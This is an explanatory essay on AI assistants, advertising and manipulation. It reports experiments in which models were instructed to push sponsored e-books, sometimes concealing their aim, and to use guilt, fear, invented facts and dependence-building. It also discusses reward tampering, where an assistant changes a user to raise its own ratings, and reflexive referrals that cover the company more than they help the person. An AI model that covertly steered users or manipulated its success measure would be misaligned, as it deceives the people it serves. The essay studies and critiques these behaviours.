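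A shop assistant on commission does much the same, but his customers know who employs him. Maya mostly asks her AI assistant about things nobody is trying to sell her, and she may trust its opinion of a mattress because it was right about her tax form.

It therefore matters a lot whether a paid offer appears beside an answer or inside it. Nearly all the advertisements that companies acknowledge appear beside the answer, but in the most worrying experiments the promotion is inside it.

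### Persuading people to choose an e-book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and chose one to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse for the reader than the others. Someone choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

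Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to one of five leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. In one of the four versions of the chat, the model showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the model had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three also included a warning to participants and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the model had instructions to hide what it was doing.

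| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
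| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The detection score is the proportion of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a chat made no significant difference by itself. Nearly all the effect came from telling the model to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly. With open persuasion, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but those who did identified the promoted books correctly about 80% of the time.

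The models praised sponsored books lavishly and gave them descriptions that were 67 words longer on average. But the strongest predictors of which conversations ended with a sponsored choice were two tactics the models used on the other books, adding caveats and describing them flatly. Salvi and colleagues caution that the models picked their own tactics, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. If they did, a reader who watches for exaggerated praise would miss the more effective tactics.

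Outright false claims were rare. Most of the persuasion would still count as trickery on Noggle's account, because it drew attention to the faults of some books but not others, for a reason unrelated to the reader.

### A different book or a new want

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take one dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in each version, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that chatting would raise this share. They interpret the result as a sign of genuine conviction, because people pushed by a model to choose books they did not want should have been more willing to take the dollar.

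That may be right, but the same result is the main reason not to treat the experiment as evidence that assistants create demand. Compared with the neutral chat, persuasion more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored title, but it didn't detectably increase how much people wanted the book they chose. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to their book, so most of them wanted it only weakly, whether or not a model had promoted it.

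The experiment was also not well suited to detecting new demand. Everybody had to choose a book, so nobody could show a lack of interest by closing the page. Each version had about 400 participants, which was enough to detect a difference of roughly ten percentage points in which books people chose, but may have been too few to detect a small rise in the share who kept their book.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, give a formula that helps to make the distinction exact. They define the commercial influence of an intervention π as

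P(*x* | do(π), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*)

This is the probability that the system recommends product *x*, or that the user selects it, with the intervention minus the same probability without the intervention. In the e-book experiment, the instruction to persuade had an average influence of 34.4 percentage points compared with the neutral chat. But the formula holds the user's preferences *u* and the context *c* fixed, and a created want would be a change in *u*.

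Qiu and Mei describe four tiers of influence, each harder to observe than the one before. Advertising can name a product, frame a product category, redirect what a user does next, or shape preferences over the long term. They find that companies and researchers have concentrated on naming products, and that evidence for deeper influence is fragmentary. The e-book experiment covers product mentions and some framing, within a single session.

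The publisher of a sponsored book would not care much about the distinction, because it sells more copies either way. Readers might not care much either, since choosing one well-liked novel over another makes little difference to them. The choice matters more when the sponsored product is worse or more expensive. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and others in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently favoured it. A traveller who took that advice would be worse off even if she had already wanted to fly.

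Salvi and colleagues then told everyone which books had been sponsored and offered the dollar again. In the versions with persuasion, the share keeping their book fell by about five points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search group it hardly changed. So most people who had kept their book still wanted it when they knew how the choice had come about. This counts for something as later endorsement, but they were deciding minutes afterwards and only a dollar was at stake. (In the end nobody received an e-book. A logistical problem, which the researchers discovered only after collecting the data, meant that they paid people the price of the book instead.)

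### Do labels protect people?

Companies and regulators rely on labels more often than on any other protection, so the version with labels is the most relevant to policy. Participants in that version knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some products, and they saw "Sponsored" next to those products throughout. More than half still chose a sponsored product. That share was 5.7 percentage points lower than in the version without labels, but the difference was not statistically significant.

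Labels may still have some effect, since the reported standard errors make the results compatible with a drop of about 12 points as well as with no drop. The timing also differed. The unlabelled group took part in late January and the labelled group from 9 to 11 February. ChatGPT's first advertisements appeared on 9 February, just after Anthropic had attacked the idea in a Super Bowl commercial. If this news made the labelled group warier, the labels may have had even less effect than the figures suggest.

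Surprisingly, the detection score reached only 35.1% when the labels were on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. The wording of the question may partly explain the score, since it asked whether people had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Somebody could see a label and still think the advice was fair, especially since the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Maya can learn from a label that somebody paid to promote a book, but not that the discouraging remarks about the other books were part of the promotion.

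An earlier experiment tested advertising without instructions to promote particular titles in a shop. *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun, Curran, Schaub and Shin, 2025) studied 179 participants and a chatbot that inserted personalised advertisements into its answers. Qiu and Mei cite this study and later ones in reporting that people often fail to notice advertisements woven into a chatbot's answers and can find such answers at least as helpful as those without them. This supports the safety argument's fourth premise, because a company that judges its assistant by ratings will not see anything wrong if users rate answers with hidden advertisements just as highly.

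*Just Ask for a Table* reports a more encouraging result, though from testing models rather than people. It repeated the flight test and found that a user's short request for a table, about 30 tokens (words or parts of words), defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This would make sense if models steer people mainly by neglecting the alternatives, because a table has a row for each flight and the same columns for all of them. Asking for a table takes little effort, but a person has to suspect the steering before she thinks of it, and most of the e-book readers suspected nothing.

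### Which assistants carry advertisements

OpenAI began showing advertisements to American users of ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. By the end of August the ads were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the totals since launch at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

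Qiu and Mei compared the official policies of the main assistants in May 2026. The table follows their account and adds later changes to ChatGPT.

| Assistant | Paid offers | What the company says about them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers and during image generation, on the Free and Go plans | Ads are labelled, separate, and do not influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below answers, chosen using the whole conversation | An "ad voice" explains how the ad relates to the conversation |
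| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and in some countries within the overview | Ads come from Google's existing auctions |
| Meta AI | No paid placement in chats disclosed | Conversations may be used to personalise ads on Meta's other platforms |
| Perplexity | Product listings, but no sponsored ones | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | No sponsored links, advertiser influence or unrequested product placements |

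Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of search, also has advertisements. Southern (2026), in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, reports an ad count that included AI Mode in the run-up to the holidays. Google said in January that it had no current plans for advertising in its separate Gemini app, according to Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*.

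OpenAI selects advertisements through an auction that weighs each bid by the advertisement's relevance to the conversation. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Has Ads for Free and Go Tier Users* (2026) reports that at launch OpenAI also used past chats by default to select them. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was asking users before personalising their advertisements. Users who decline get advertisements based on the current topic, their rough location and their type of device. Under both arrangements, advertisers receive the total numbers of views and clicks but not the conversations.

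OpenAI's launch rules excluded advertisements from health and other sensitive topics, so Maya should not see one next to an answer about insomnia. She could see one if she asked about mattresses. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how a model can identify which of billions of personal questions are sensitive. A tired person's question about mattresses can be close to a question about health.

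Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer that refuses advertising. It says a conversation with Claude is not the right place for ads. It also uses this refusal as a selling point and paid to advertise it during the Super Bowl. Refusing ads removes one reason to favour a particular seller's product, but a company that relies on subscriptions still gains when its customers keep coming back.

### Checking the promises

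The central promise in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* is "answer independence", which means that advertisements do not influence answers and that OpenAI optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. OpenAI also says that the advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its answers.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution in October 2026, describes a large outside audit of who sees the advertisements. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races. In more than 127,000 conversations, they collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, about three per hundred conversations. The advertisements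 were clearly separate from the answers and generally promoted companies rather than individual products.

Accounts linked to lower household incomes were more likely to see advertisements. Each additional $1,000 in an account's linked median household income was associated with 0.98 times the odds of seeing one. If that holds across the whole range, a $50,000 higher income corresponds to about a third of the odds. The audit does not show why. Advertisers may have valued some accounts more than others, for example, or the accounts' conversations may have differed. The audit found no significant relationship with race, but its sample was too small to rule one out.

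It is easier to confirm that ads are visibly separate from answers than that advertisers have no influence on the answers. An answer could favour an advertiser even when the ad itself sits in a labelled box below. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out, users cannot tell whether someone has subtly adjusted the answers, because they have no access to the training. Researchers could partly test for this without that access by asking the same shopping questions every week and checking whether a brand appears in more answers, or is described more warmly, after it starts to advertise. They would need to compare it with similar brands that do not advertise, since a firm often advertises when it has a new product that deserves more attention anyway.

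When a question suggests that someone wants to buy something, ChatGPT can show pictures, prices and shops. OpenAI does not count these product results as advertisements. Its help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* used to state that ChatGPT selected the products independently and that they were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". In November 2026 OpenAI removed those assurances and kept only the statement that product results are not ads.

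AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* gives what it calls the cynical reading, that OpenAI is making room for marketing partners to influence recommendations outside the official advertisements. The page's new wording lists price, reviews, availability and the user's context among the things ChatGPT may consider. It doesn't mention payment or show that any partner influences recommendations, but the page no longer contains a promise about partnerships that users could hold OpenAI to.

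According to the page, product pictures may also carry labels such as "Most popular", which ChatGPT generates and nobody guarantees. Such a label is very similar to the sign in Koralus's restaurant app, and it can redirect a user's choice without an advertiser's involvement.

Advertisers can also influence an AI assistant's answers by paying to influence its sources. AdExchanger reports that Amazon has launched Conversational Briefs, which lets brands pay to affect relevant AI search results. An assistant could repeat material that somebody else had paid to place, even if its owner kept a promise not to sell influence over answers.

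### The case for advertising

OpenAI's main defence is that advertising helps pay for a free service that more than a billion people use each week. This is a real benefit, especially for people who could not afford a subscription. Free users can also refuse the advertisements in exchange for fewer free messages. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* found that most of its consumer panel would tolerate advertisements for free access, but disliked any blurring of the line between information and promotion. That distinction seems right. OpenAI reached its first billion dollars a year with advertisements kept apart from the answers, so the need to fund free access is a weak argument for putting them inside the answers.

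Advertisements can also be useful. OpenAI says they can show people options they might not otherwise have found. Reply B does this, and Maya might well be glad to hear of a small mattress maker. But in the e-book experiment, the models persuaded most people to choose titles that the researchers had sponsored at random, so a model's success in persuading someone is poor evidence that the product suits them. Advertisements can also be irrelevant. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026), ChatGPT showed a user an advertisement for pet food in November while making him an image, although his conversation had nothing to do with dogs.

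For now, the advertisements may be too weak to steer many people. Digiday's *In graphic detail* (2026) reports that fewer than half of eligible users in the most established markets see them, and that there are doubts about whether clicks lead to sales. OpenAI's published arrangement most resembles the experiment's neutral chat, where sponsored books did little better than on a search page. It includes nothing like a chatbot instructed to talk people into a product.

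dfewer argues in *Advertising Will Change AI* that advertisers become a second customer, and that a developer will end up optimising its users for advertisers instead of improving its tool for users. If advertisements beside answers sell poorly, the company and its advertisers both have a reason to try stronger forms of advertising. Battelle (2026) notes in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* that OpenAI has reserved the right to "support additional formats, objectives and buying models".

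In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios (*OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*, 2026) that the company aims to maintain the trust people place in ChatGPT for important and personal tasks. A company caught biasing its answers would probably lose many customers. But that risk restrains a company only to the extent that people can notice the bias, and when the models in the e-book experiment concealed their aim, about 85% of participants reported no bias.

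Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More* describes a format that already comes closer to persuasion in conversation. Sponsored Business Agents let customers chat inside ChatGPT with a program that represents a particular business. A mattress maker has an obvious reason to have its agent recommend its own mattresses, and Maya might treat the agent with the caution she would show in a shop. But the agent is in the same app as the adviser that helped with her tax form, and the e-book readers who were warned and saw the labels still mostly chose what the chatbot was promoting.

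## How to tell a helpful suggestion from manipulation

Most of the e-book readers who saw "Sponsored" labels still chose a book that the chatbot was promoting, so labelling a sales pitch does not make it advice. The philosophers' definitions of manipulation don't settle the matter either, because they conflict on common product features. But a designer, regulator or user can still judge a particular suggestion fairly well by asking six ordinary questions about it.

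### Six questions

Each question comes with a case that shows why it is not enough by itself.

1. **Whose aim does the suggestion serve?** Advice should help the user get something she was already trying to get. But suppose an assistant gets Maya to bed by telling her that a single late night permanently damages the brain. This serves her aim of sleeping more, and it still manipulates her.
2. **Would it still work if the user knew its purpose?** Imagine adding a sentence that explains why the suggestion is there. A charity's chatbot could admit that it is describing a sick puppy to make people feel guilty enough to donate, and many of them would feel guilty and donate anyway.
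3. **Does it give reasons that bear on the user's own goals?** An assistant could give Maya five true and relevant reasons to buy a mattress without mentioning that a very similar one costs half as much. (A question can also fail in the other direction. A passenger who shouts "Stop!" at a driver gives no reasons and manipulates nobody.)
4. **Is it easy to refuse and to reverse?** Many more people register as organ donors if the form signs them up unless they opt out. Opting out is easy, but the default works through inertia, not because anyone has thought about donation. Carroll and colleagues give this as an example of influence that some people would call beneficial manipulation.
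5. **Would the user endorse it later?** A man who buys a worthless charm against burglars, and then has no burglary, may be glad of it for years.
6. **Would the assistant have made it without the commercial motive?** A chatbot run by unpaid volunteers could still flatter Maya into quitting her job, if its training had rewarded flattery.

The questions cover different things, so a majority of the answers shouldn't decide whether a suggestion is manipulative. The questions about purpose and reasons concern how a suggestion influences the user, so bad answers to them are the strongest evidence of manipulation. A commercial motive is a reason to look more carefully, but it doesn't prove manipulation. Ease of refusal mostly affects how much damage a bad suggestion can do. A user's later endorsement comes too late to help that user, but it can help a company decide what to show others.

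As a rough test, a suggestion is helpful if it would persuade the user for reasons she accepts, even after she learned who gains from it and what it left out. The main exception is influence she asked for in advance.

### Maya's four replies

| Question | Reply A: ordinary advice | Reply B: an unfamiliar method | Reply C: a paid app | Reply D: nightly teasers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose aim? | Maya's | Maya's | Maya's and the app maker's | Mostly the company's |
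| Works if she knows the purpose? | Yes | Yes | Depends on the wording | Probably not |
| Relevant reasons? | Yes | Yes | Depends on the wording | No |
| Easy to refuse and reverse? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she can cancel | At first |
| Endorsed later? | Probably | If the method helps | If the app helps | Unclear |
| Made without the commercial motive? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not | Unknown |
| Verdict | Helpful | Helpful | Depends on the wording | Manipulative |

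Like Reply A, Reply B is not manipulation, even though it created a want. If the method turned out to be useless, the reply would have been bad advice, but still not manipulation, because the mistake was honest.

Reply C could be helpful or manipulative. Suppose the assistant says that the app's maker pays the assistant's owner, that the app helps some people keep regular hours, and that a free sleep diary might do the same job. Maya can weigh all of this, and if she still wants the app, there is little to object to. If the assistant instead says that everyone with insomnia is switching to this app, and mentions neither the payment nor the diary, it is relying on her not wanting to be left out and not knowing about the diary, even though the payment is the same.

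Reply D does worst on the questions about purpose and reasons. A teaser about "one mistake" that ruins people's sleep works only because it withholds the mistake. It would hardly work if the assistant admitted that it was doing this to keep Maya typing. The assistant could instead say that it can also explain how alcohol affects sleep, and let Maya decide whether she cares. She can easily ignore any one teaser, but after some weeks the habit of responding may be harder to resist, so the answer to the question about refusal can change over time.

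The verdict on Reply D is about its method, so it holds even if nobody planned the teasers. Whether a system without intentions can manipulate anyone in the strict sense matters more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding whether the company should remove the teasers.

### Four harder cases

In the first case, Maya mentions that she has twice nodded off while driving, and the assistant replies that this could kill her and that she should not drive until she has slept. In the second, she asks her language app to keep a streak and take away points if she misses a day. In the third, she asks for bedtime tips and mentions that she wakes up gasping, and the assistant suggests seeing a doctor, which she had not asked about. In the fourth, she asks for the best mattress she can afford, and the maker of the best one pays the assistant's owner.

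| Question | Frightening warning | Streak she asked for | Unrequested "see a doctor" | Sponsored mattress that is also the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose aim? | Maya's | Maya's and the company's | Maya's, and perhaps the company's | Maya's and the maker's |
| Works if she knows the purpose? | Yes | Yes, she set it up | Yes | Probably |
| Relevant reasons? | Yes, if it states the risk accurately | No | Yes, if it mentions the gasping | Yes, if it describes rivals fairly |
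| Easy to refuse and reverse? | Yes | Not very, on purpose | Yes | Yes, if she can return it |
| Endorsed later? | Probably | She endorsed it beforehand | Probably | Probably |
| Made without the commercial motive? | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Only if the choice did not depend on the payment |
| Verdict | Helpful | Helpful while she can switch it off | Helpful | Helpful, if the assistant discloses the payment |

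Fear is a reasonable response to a warning about falling asleep at the wheel. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), counts an appeal to fear as manipulative only if it exaggerates a real danger or invents one. This seems like the right distinction, but applying it requires knowing how big the danger is. True statements can also exaggerate. If a habit raises somebody's risk of a disease from one in a million to two in a million, saying only that it doubles the risk is accurate but misleading.

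The streak gives Maya no reason to learn Spanish, and it makes stopping unpleasant, so it fails two questions. It is still acceptable because she asked for this kind of pressure. But if the app raises the penalty or starts sending reminders at midnight, it goes beyond what she agreed to. She should also be able to turn the streak off as easily as she turned it on.

**The doctor.** This suggestion has no commercial motive, but a company might want its assistant to send everyone to a doctor so that nobody can sue over bad advice. Anthropic worries about a similar habit in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how it wants its assistant to behave. If it trained Claude to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic came up, even when this was not in the person's interest, Claude might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person. Referring Maya to a doctor because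 she wakes up gasping is useful, but if every answer ended with that advice, she would soon learn to skip it. A suggestion can therefore do badly on some of these questions because it is unhelpful, without being manipulative.

The payment behind the mattress recommendation does Maya no harm this time, but she would like to know whether that was luck. The assistant's owner could find out by moving the payment to a rival mattress, asking the same question many times, and checking whether the recommendation moves too. If it does, the assistant is recommending whichever mattress carries the payment, and this time that happened to be the best one. Qiu and Mei's formula for commercial influence is based on a similar comparison. Maya cannot run this test herself, which is a good reason for somebody independent to run it.

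### What the written rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a section called "No other objectives", which commits the company to benefiting the user rather than pursuing revenue or time on the site that does the user no good. This section addresses whose aim a suggestion serves and whether it was made for money. An assistant that gave Reply C because the app's maker paid for it would break the rule.

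A rule about objectives would, on its own, miss two kinds of case. The first is a lie meant to benefit the user, such as the one about brain damage that gets Maya to bed. The second is influence that nobody intended. ChatGPT's teasers may have been an example, and they seem to have stopped only about a week before OpenAI published its explanation on 25 March. Somebody would also have to decide which time on the site is beneficial, and Maya and the company could disagree about her midnight chats.

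Anthropic published its constitution on 21 January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a move away from training the model on a simple list of rules. Anthropic says that Claude should not encourage people to use it excessively, or to rely on it, if this is not in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to improve. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

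The constitution treats flattery and manipulation as corrosive but also treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, so Claude should not lecture Maya about her screen time every night. If she relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

This is closer to the six questions than a rule about revenue is, but it relies heavily on users' endorsement, which a product can shape. It also leaves most of the judgement to Claude. Anthropic accepts that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate than fixed rules, and warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. Claude may be especially likely to miss a nightly habit, because any one conversation about sleep can look sensible.

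Another gap concerns operators, the businesses that build products on Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to follow an operator's unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, but to give them less benefit of the doubt the more harm they could do. An instruction to mention the operator's own sleep app first has an obvious business reason and looks fairly harmless, so Claude would probably follow it. Maya might not be able to see the instruction.

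Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. The European Commission's guidelines on the prohibition keep this condition. It would probably exclude all four of Maya's replies from the ban, including Reply D, unless she lost enough sleep to become ill. It would also exclude the chatbots that talked people into sponsored e-books.

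Such a threshold makes sense because a ban on every manipulative sentence would cover a lot of ordinary advertising. But small harms can add up. If an assistant kept ten million people awake for an extra 20 minutes, they would together lose more than three million hours of sleep that night, though no single person would be harmed much. The threshold is also hard to study because researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm to the people in their experiments. They measure small changes instead, and somebody then has to guess what those changes imply about large ones.

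The six questions also have gaps. They apply to one suggestion at a time, so they can miss a gradual change that results from hundreds of acceptable suggestions. Some of the answers depend on facts that only the company has. The questions also don't measure how much harm a suggestion does, which a regulator with limited staff needs to know.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

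Measuring manipulation means measuring both propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how often those tactics change people's beliefs or actions. People easily confuse the two, but a model could use these tactics constantly without convincing anyone, or succeed on its only attempt.

Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. Participants who chose sleep, one of the health topics, read about two invented sleep tablets. One worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% groggy the next morning. The other took 60 to 90 minutes to work and had few side effects.

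Participants first rated their preference between the tablets from 0 to 100. Some then read a set of cards, and the rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Both the cards and the model favoured the tablet the researchers had picked. Afterwards, participants rated the tablets again and could give up some of a cash bonus for a trial of the one they now preferred. In the other experiments, they could donate to a campaign or stake money on an investment.

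The model had one of two sets of instructions. In the first, it had a hidden goal and orders to use particular manipulative tactics to achieve it. In the second, it had only the hidden goal, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or make up information. Another language model then checked the replies for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or maligning an out-group
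- making people doubt the sources around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when ordered to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal. Both figures come from the public-policy conversations, the only ones in which the researchers counted tactics. The 8.8% arguably matters more for products, since a company is much more likely to give its assistant a sales target than to order it to make people feel guilty.

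If people changed their minds because of tactics, the first group should have done so much more often. The table shows how many people switched to the side the cards or the model favoured, out of those who began on the opposite side. The percentages come from the study's published counts.

| Topic | Read cards | Model with only a hidden goal | Model with orders to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
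| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In public policy, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when instructed to, but the share of people who switched was not significantly higher. The share who switched in finance was not significantly higher either, though among people who already leaned the model's way, significantly more moved further in that direction. In health, the instructions made a significant difference. More tactics only sometimes went with more success, so a company cannot judge its assistant's influence by counting manipulative phrases.

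Some tactics may put people off. People were less likely to end up agreeing when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to agree when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. A person's resistance could also come first and lead the model to appeal to guilt.

The health experiments also offer evidence on whether an assistant can create demand. After reading the cards, 10% of people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement, compared with 10% after talking to the model with only a hidden goal and 11% after talking to the model with orders to manipulate, and these differences are not significant. The manipulative model changed which supplement people preferred without measurably changing how many would pay for one, much as the persuasive chatbots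 changed which e-book people chose without making them value it more. In finance, however, talking to either version of the model raised the share who staked their bonus from 52% to 60% or more.

Akbulut and colleagues call their second measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds in response to a good argument. No group in the study talked to a model that argued for the same side and disclosed its aims. The comparison with the cards therefore mixes the effect of manipulation with the effect of having a conversation, in which people can ask about whatever they did not understand.

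The results also varied by topic and country. People in India differed significantly from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Participants rated the model as more repetitive and less helpful in the health conversations than in the others, perhaps because it was built to be cautious about medical subjects. A company that tested its assistant only on American voters would therefore learn little about how it sells supplements in India.

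A smaller study found a simpler pattern. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people both neutral and manipulative replies and scored their responses from 0 to 1 on an index that combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction. Scores averaged 0.22 for neutral replies and 0.58 for replies that claimed expert authority, and they rose with the strength of the manipulation. This does not strictly contradict the DeepMind result, since a reply can contain one strong tactic or several weak ones.

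It is weaker evidence, though, because the participants came from academic mailing lists and professional online communities, and the paper gives the correlation between strength and effect as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. Asif and colleagues also followed people for a week, which few such studies do. Authority claims scored 0.61 on their index of how far the effects had persisted by then, but neutral replies scored 0.32, so it is hard to tell what the index measures.

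### Model judges and simulated users

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers also use benchmarks, standard sets of test prompts. DarkBench, from 2025, tests a model's answers to single prompts for manipulative design patterns, including flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. It can measure how often a model does these things, but it doesn't involve users, so it can't show whether the answers change anyone's mind.

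*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in four-turn conversations across 1,000 situations, including consumer advice and emotional support. GPT-4o played the user, with an assigned personality and weaknesses. It also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, for a maximum of 150 points. Four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) averaged more than 30. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it is about as capable, which suggests that more capable models need not be more manipulative.

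The researchers also instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to push the user towards an option, prolong the conversation or make the user more dependent. It then encouraged dependence more and used more emotional blackmail. Instructions to respect the user's autonomy had the opposite effect. With GPT-5.4, neither kind of instruction much changed how well the simulated user resisted.

In these conversations, too, a strategy's frequency was a poor guide to its effectiveness. The simulated user's resistance fell most steeply with three fairly rare strategies: made-up facts, false claims of authority, and small concessions used as bait. But Yue and colleagues concede that a simulated user may lack a real user's unpredictable emotions and stubbornness. The same model also played the user and scored the attacks, so a bias in that model about which strategies work on people may have affected both the user's responses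 and the scores.

Akbulut and colleagues' study gives some idea of how far such substitutes can mislead. On clear examples, their model judge agreed with experts about 95% of the time. On a deliberately difficult set, it agreed with two people who had no special training only 57% of the time. The researchers then asked experts to label a few of the difficult replies, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement with the experts was 0.15 for the model and slightly below zero for the untrained people. So the model was a slightly better judge than they were, but hard cases may have no agreed answer. Appeals to fear are an example, since judging whether a reply exaggerates a danger requires knowing how great the danger is.

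Simulated users changed the results even more. When another language model played the participant, the share of replies with manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the model told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the model given only a hidden goal. The researchers think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation, though they were also free to give the model harsher instructions when no real person would read the replies.

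## Whether steering wants is a safety problem

Google DeepMind treats its work on manipulation as safety research, and Akbulut and colleagues note that the company first published some of the results in documents released with Gemini 3 Pro. The jury in Kaley's case treated endless feeds as negligence, and the European Commission treats them as a possible breach of its rules for large platforms. The safety label matters in practice because developers usually test for safety risks before they release a model, and may hold it back, whereas complaints about a product's effect on its customers mostly arrive afterwards.

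At least three arguments support calling the steering of wants a safety problem. They rest on different premises, so a reader could accept one and reject the others.

### Tampering with the measure of success

Suppose a cleaning robot earns points whenever its camera sees no dirt. It could clean the floor, or it could cover the camera. AI researchers call covering the camera reward tampering, because the robot interferes with the thing that measures its success. A product might do something similar to a person:

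1. A system trained on clicks or ratings uses a person's reactions as its measure of success.
2. Its developers want high scores because they take them as evidence that the system serves that person.
3. The system can also raise its score by changing the person.
4. A score raised in this way is poor evidence that the system serves her.
5. Raising a score by interfering with its measure is a safety failure.

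Therefore, changing people to raise a score is a safety failure.

The third premise is the influence incentive. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with a longer version of the story of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Suppose training rewarded the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction. If soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, the assistant would learn to soothe her, and Alice would end up eating badly without guilt. Her satisfaction would be real, and she would endorse how the assistant produced it.

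The comparison with the robot is weaker here. When the robot covers its camera, the floor is still dirty and the reading is false, but Alice's satisfaction is real. A critic can therefore call the argument paternalist. To conclude that the assistant tampered with the measure, someone, probably at an AI company, has to decide that Alice's earlier preferences were the accurate ones. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In such a situation, mathematics can't determine which of Alice's preferences the assistant should follow.

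This is a good objection to a developer who wants to rank people's wants, but the fourth premise doesn't require a ranking. The assistant would have soothed Alice whether or not that was good for her, because it earned points for her satisfaction. One can object to that without having an opinion about burgers, just as one can object to Galbraith's doctor without denying that his victims need hospital beds.

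Even people who accept some paternalism can object to commercial steering. Koralus quotes Sunstein's argument that many nudges are justified, or even obligatory, for the sake of people's welfare or autonomy. But Sunstein rules out nudges with illicit ends, such as helping powerful private groups. He also says that officials should be transparent and avoid manipulation. An undisclosed payment for recommending Maya's sleep app would fail that standard.

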